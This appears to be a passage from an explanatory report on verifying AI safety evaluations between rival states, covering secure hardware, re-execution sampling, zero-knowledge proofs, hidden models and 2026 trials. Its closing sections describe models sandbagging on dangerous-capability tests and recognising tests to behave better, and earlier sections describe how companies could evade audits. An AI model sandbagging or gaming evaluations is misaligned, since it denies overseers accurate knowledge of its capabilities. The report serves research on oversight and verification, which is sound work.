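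Security is the bigger problem. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but says AMD won't fix it, because the company doesn't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position.

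A bank that rents cloud servers may find this risk acceptable, but rival states would have to agree on where to put the machine. The company being tested could forge the signature on a good score if the machine were in its own building, and the laboratory could steal the weights if it hosted the machine instead. The manufacturer is also a problem for China, because the signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip, and AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware so that each side can choose which signature to believe, but then breaking the security of any one chip would be enough to leak the secrets.

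### Hardware that both sides could trust

Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster of computers, guarded by both sides, that could take in a lot of information but let very little out. The two sides could look for hidden flaws in the chips by taking a random sample apart layer by layer and comparing the circuits with the published design. That destroys the sampled chips and requires designers to reveal their circuits, at least to the inspectors.

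Other proposals would build the guarantees into the chips or next to them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The design would be public so that engineers in any country could look for backdoors. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

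A newer design from Oxford University is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that records a cluster's traffic using simple optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. A splitter is much easier to inspect than a chip with billions of transistors, so this design seems a better starting point for two countries that suspect each other's chips.

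Political will can replace some of this technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could watch the company run the test, much as Soviet and American teams watched each other's nuclear tests in 1988. But the inspectors might see too much, and they would still need a way to tell that they were watching the right model.

### Repeating a random sample

Inspectors can check the signed record by running some of the requests again and comparing the answers, a method called re-execution. This requires the model's weights, so they would do it on a second machine that both sides guard. Repeating 60 of 1,000 requests takes about 6% of the original computing time.

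Until recently the answers didn't always match, even when nobody had cheated. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips do many additions in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests being handled at once. If inspectors accept approximate matches for this reason, a cheat can hide small changes among the rounding errors.

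*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Of these conditions, only the number of simultaneous requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts every bit of several Nvidia chips' output without using those chips. So far it has reproduced a full pass through a model of only 4 billion parameters.

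If 5% of the records are false, inspectors who repeat the answers in 60 randomly chosen records will catch at least one false record about 95% of the time. Each chosen record has a 95% chance of being true, so the chance that all 60 are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The total number of records hardly matters, so a sample of 60 works about as well for ten million records as for ten thousand.

Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If the American company's model gave harmful help on 30 requests but the company claimed 20, it would have to falsify only 10 of the 1,000 records, or 1%. Repeating 60 requests would catch this about 45% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). A test of 1,000 requests is short enough that inspectors should repeat all of it. Sampling is more useful for the logs of a model in daily use, which can contain millions of answers. About 300 repeats would catch a 1% fraud in those logs 95%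 of the time.

The company has to hand over hashes of all its records before anyone chooses the sample. Otherwise it could correct any false records that were chosen. The two sides should choose the sample together, because the company alone would avoid the false records and the inspectors alone might pick the requests that reveal the most about the model. Each side can pick a secret number, publish a hash of it, and reveal the number once both hashes are published. The sum of the two numbers determines the sample. Neither side can steer the sum, because each fixed its own number before seeing the other's.

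### Is this the model that customers use?

A company might show inspectors one model and give its customers another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model but replaces it with an unbiased one during an audit.

Secure hardware can prevent a company from testing one model and deploying another, if the company also uses that hardware to serve customers. In the Cambridge design, the processor hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the hash differs from that of the tested model. Each customer can get a signed record linking the answer to the tested model and its score. A large company could probably accept the slowdown of a few per cent, but a foreign inspector would still have to trust hardware in the company's own data centres.

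A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware. It proves mathematically that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer, and it reveals nothing else about the weights. The company translates the model's calculation into a huge set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The checker then issues random challenges, which a company with a false answer would almost certainly fail.

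Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. If each of the 1,000 requests needed one such pass, the proofs would take more than nine days on one chip, and leading models are far larger. The fastest system listed, Attestable's, handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take less than three hours. Xia and colleagues warn that the systems differ too much for direct comparison, but the gap suggests that proofs may not always take as long as they did on older systems.

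Proof systems typically work on a version of the model that uses whole numbers or fixed decimals. Even if a proof took little computation, the company would have to deploy that version or show that it behaves like the one it does deploy. For tests of agents, a proof about the model alone also doesn't cover the simulated office or the tools that the agent uses.

Anchuri and colleagues make proving faster by checking only part of the calculation. The company commits to all the intermediate values, and the checker examines a few random paths from the answer back to the question. This takes milliseconds, but it reveals some of the model's internal values. It is also designed to detect only a substantially different model, so a slightly altered one might pass. The method could still work well as a quick, frequent check between more thorough inspections.

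The simplest check, which needs no new technology, is for inspectors to send the published requests to the model through its API and compare the score with the reported one. A matching score is weak evidence, because the company could recognise those requests and send them to the tested model while giving other users a different one. But a very different score would at least need explaining.

### The secret second model

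Inspectors can sample only the records that a company gives them. If the company runs a second model and keeps no record of it, inspectors won't find that model by repeating recorded answers, whether they repeat 60 or 60,000. Baker and colleagues distinguish between hiding a model in a data centre that inspectors know about and hiding it in one that they don't.

In a known data centre, inspectors can compare the work the company declares with the work its chips could have done. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 95% of them, the remaining 36,000 are enough to run 50 chips all month, which could serve a secret model to a small team. Honest companies will have gaps in their records too. Scher and Thiergart warn that a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to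 save memory. An inspector would find it hard to tell these extra operations from hidden work.

Recording the traffic between chips could narrow these gaps. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes the same design, inspectors would receive only signed hashes of the traffic, while the company kept the readable version. Inspectors could later ask to check a random part of the traffic.

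Finding an unknown data centre is mainly a job for spies and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to detect forbidden AI research and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. The template is an American programme that pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30% of the penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Money alone probably won't be enough, because an engineer who reports to a rival state's inspectors might be prosecuted for spying. The paper also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

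Scher also lists short-notice inspections as an option. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows them at any site in a member state, but no country has ever requested one. For companies that declare their work, Scher would station auditors on site permanently, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. These auditors might notice staff using an undeclared model, which no hash would reveal.

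### What exists in 2026

Most trials so far have involved partners who already trusted each other. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test that OpenMined, Anthropic and UK AISI ran in 2024 on Nvidia's secure hardware. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a closed, frontier-class model. The testers were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American research institute for AI auditing. They used unpublished questions from the Singapore institute and MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks. According to OpenMined, whose software ran the tests, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

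This trial was an important step because it protected real secrets on both sides. But it used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from an older generation, and the secure hardware was in Google's own cloud. A tester who distrusted Google would have to worry that someone with access to the servers could read the questions or forge the record.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a US government research agreement in March on testing AI when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security. The announcement doesn't mention foreign models or give a date for a first trial. CAISI will need such methods more if Chinese companies stop releasing their models' weights.

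How close these methods are to ready depends on how hard a state tries to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, finds that countries could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Some of these could be verified on existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a progress report by the research group Amodo, which found the algorithms for re-execution well advanced but the physical security of the machines behind schedule. Nobody had begun red-teaming the re-execution method, so confidence in it rests largely on tests in which nobody was trying to cheat.

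### What an honest record can't show

A record that passes every check proves that a particular model gave particular answers, but the model may still be more dangerous than its score suggests.

A verified test result can still be misleading if the model is sandbagging, or performing below its ability. A company could train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or the model could come to do so without anyone intending it. Either way, the fingerprint would match and the signature would be valid. Re-execution doesn't help, because the same model given the same request will underperform in the same way. Petrie and colleagues describe making tests robust against such training as a very difficult open problem. Chips that kept records of training might show that a company hadn't trained its model to underperform, but inspectors would probably have to closely examine training details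 that the company wants to keep private.

A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. A sealed run could make this more likely, since an unbroken series of dangerous requests looks little like everyday use. Testers could instead mix their requests into the normal traffic of a model whose fingerprint they have checked. To keep those requests secret, the company would have to run its ordinary service on secure hardware as well. Even then, a request for help with a weapon may stand out from the rest of the traffic.

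Finally, the testers may fail to draw out what a model can do. A sealed test containing only CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests would have certified GLM-5.2 as cautious, although the model never refused to write exploits when CAISI stated no malicious purpose. To find such a weakness, testers usually have to read the model's answers to decide what to try next, and they can't do that if they see only a score.

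Scher and Thiergart accept that good tests may require retraining the model or examining its internal workings. They suggest letting inspectors do this inside a guarded data centre, though the inspectors would learn more about the model than its owner might like. They also suggest that both countries build an AI tester together that reports only its conclusions, but each country would then have to check the tester for sandbagging too. For sufficiently advanced models, they think it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything the model can do.
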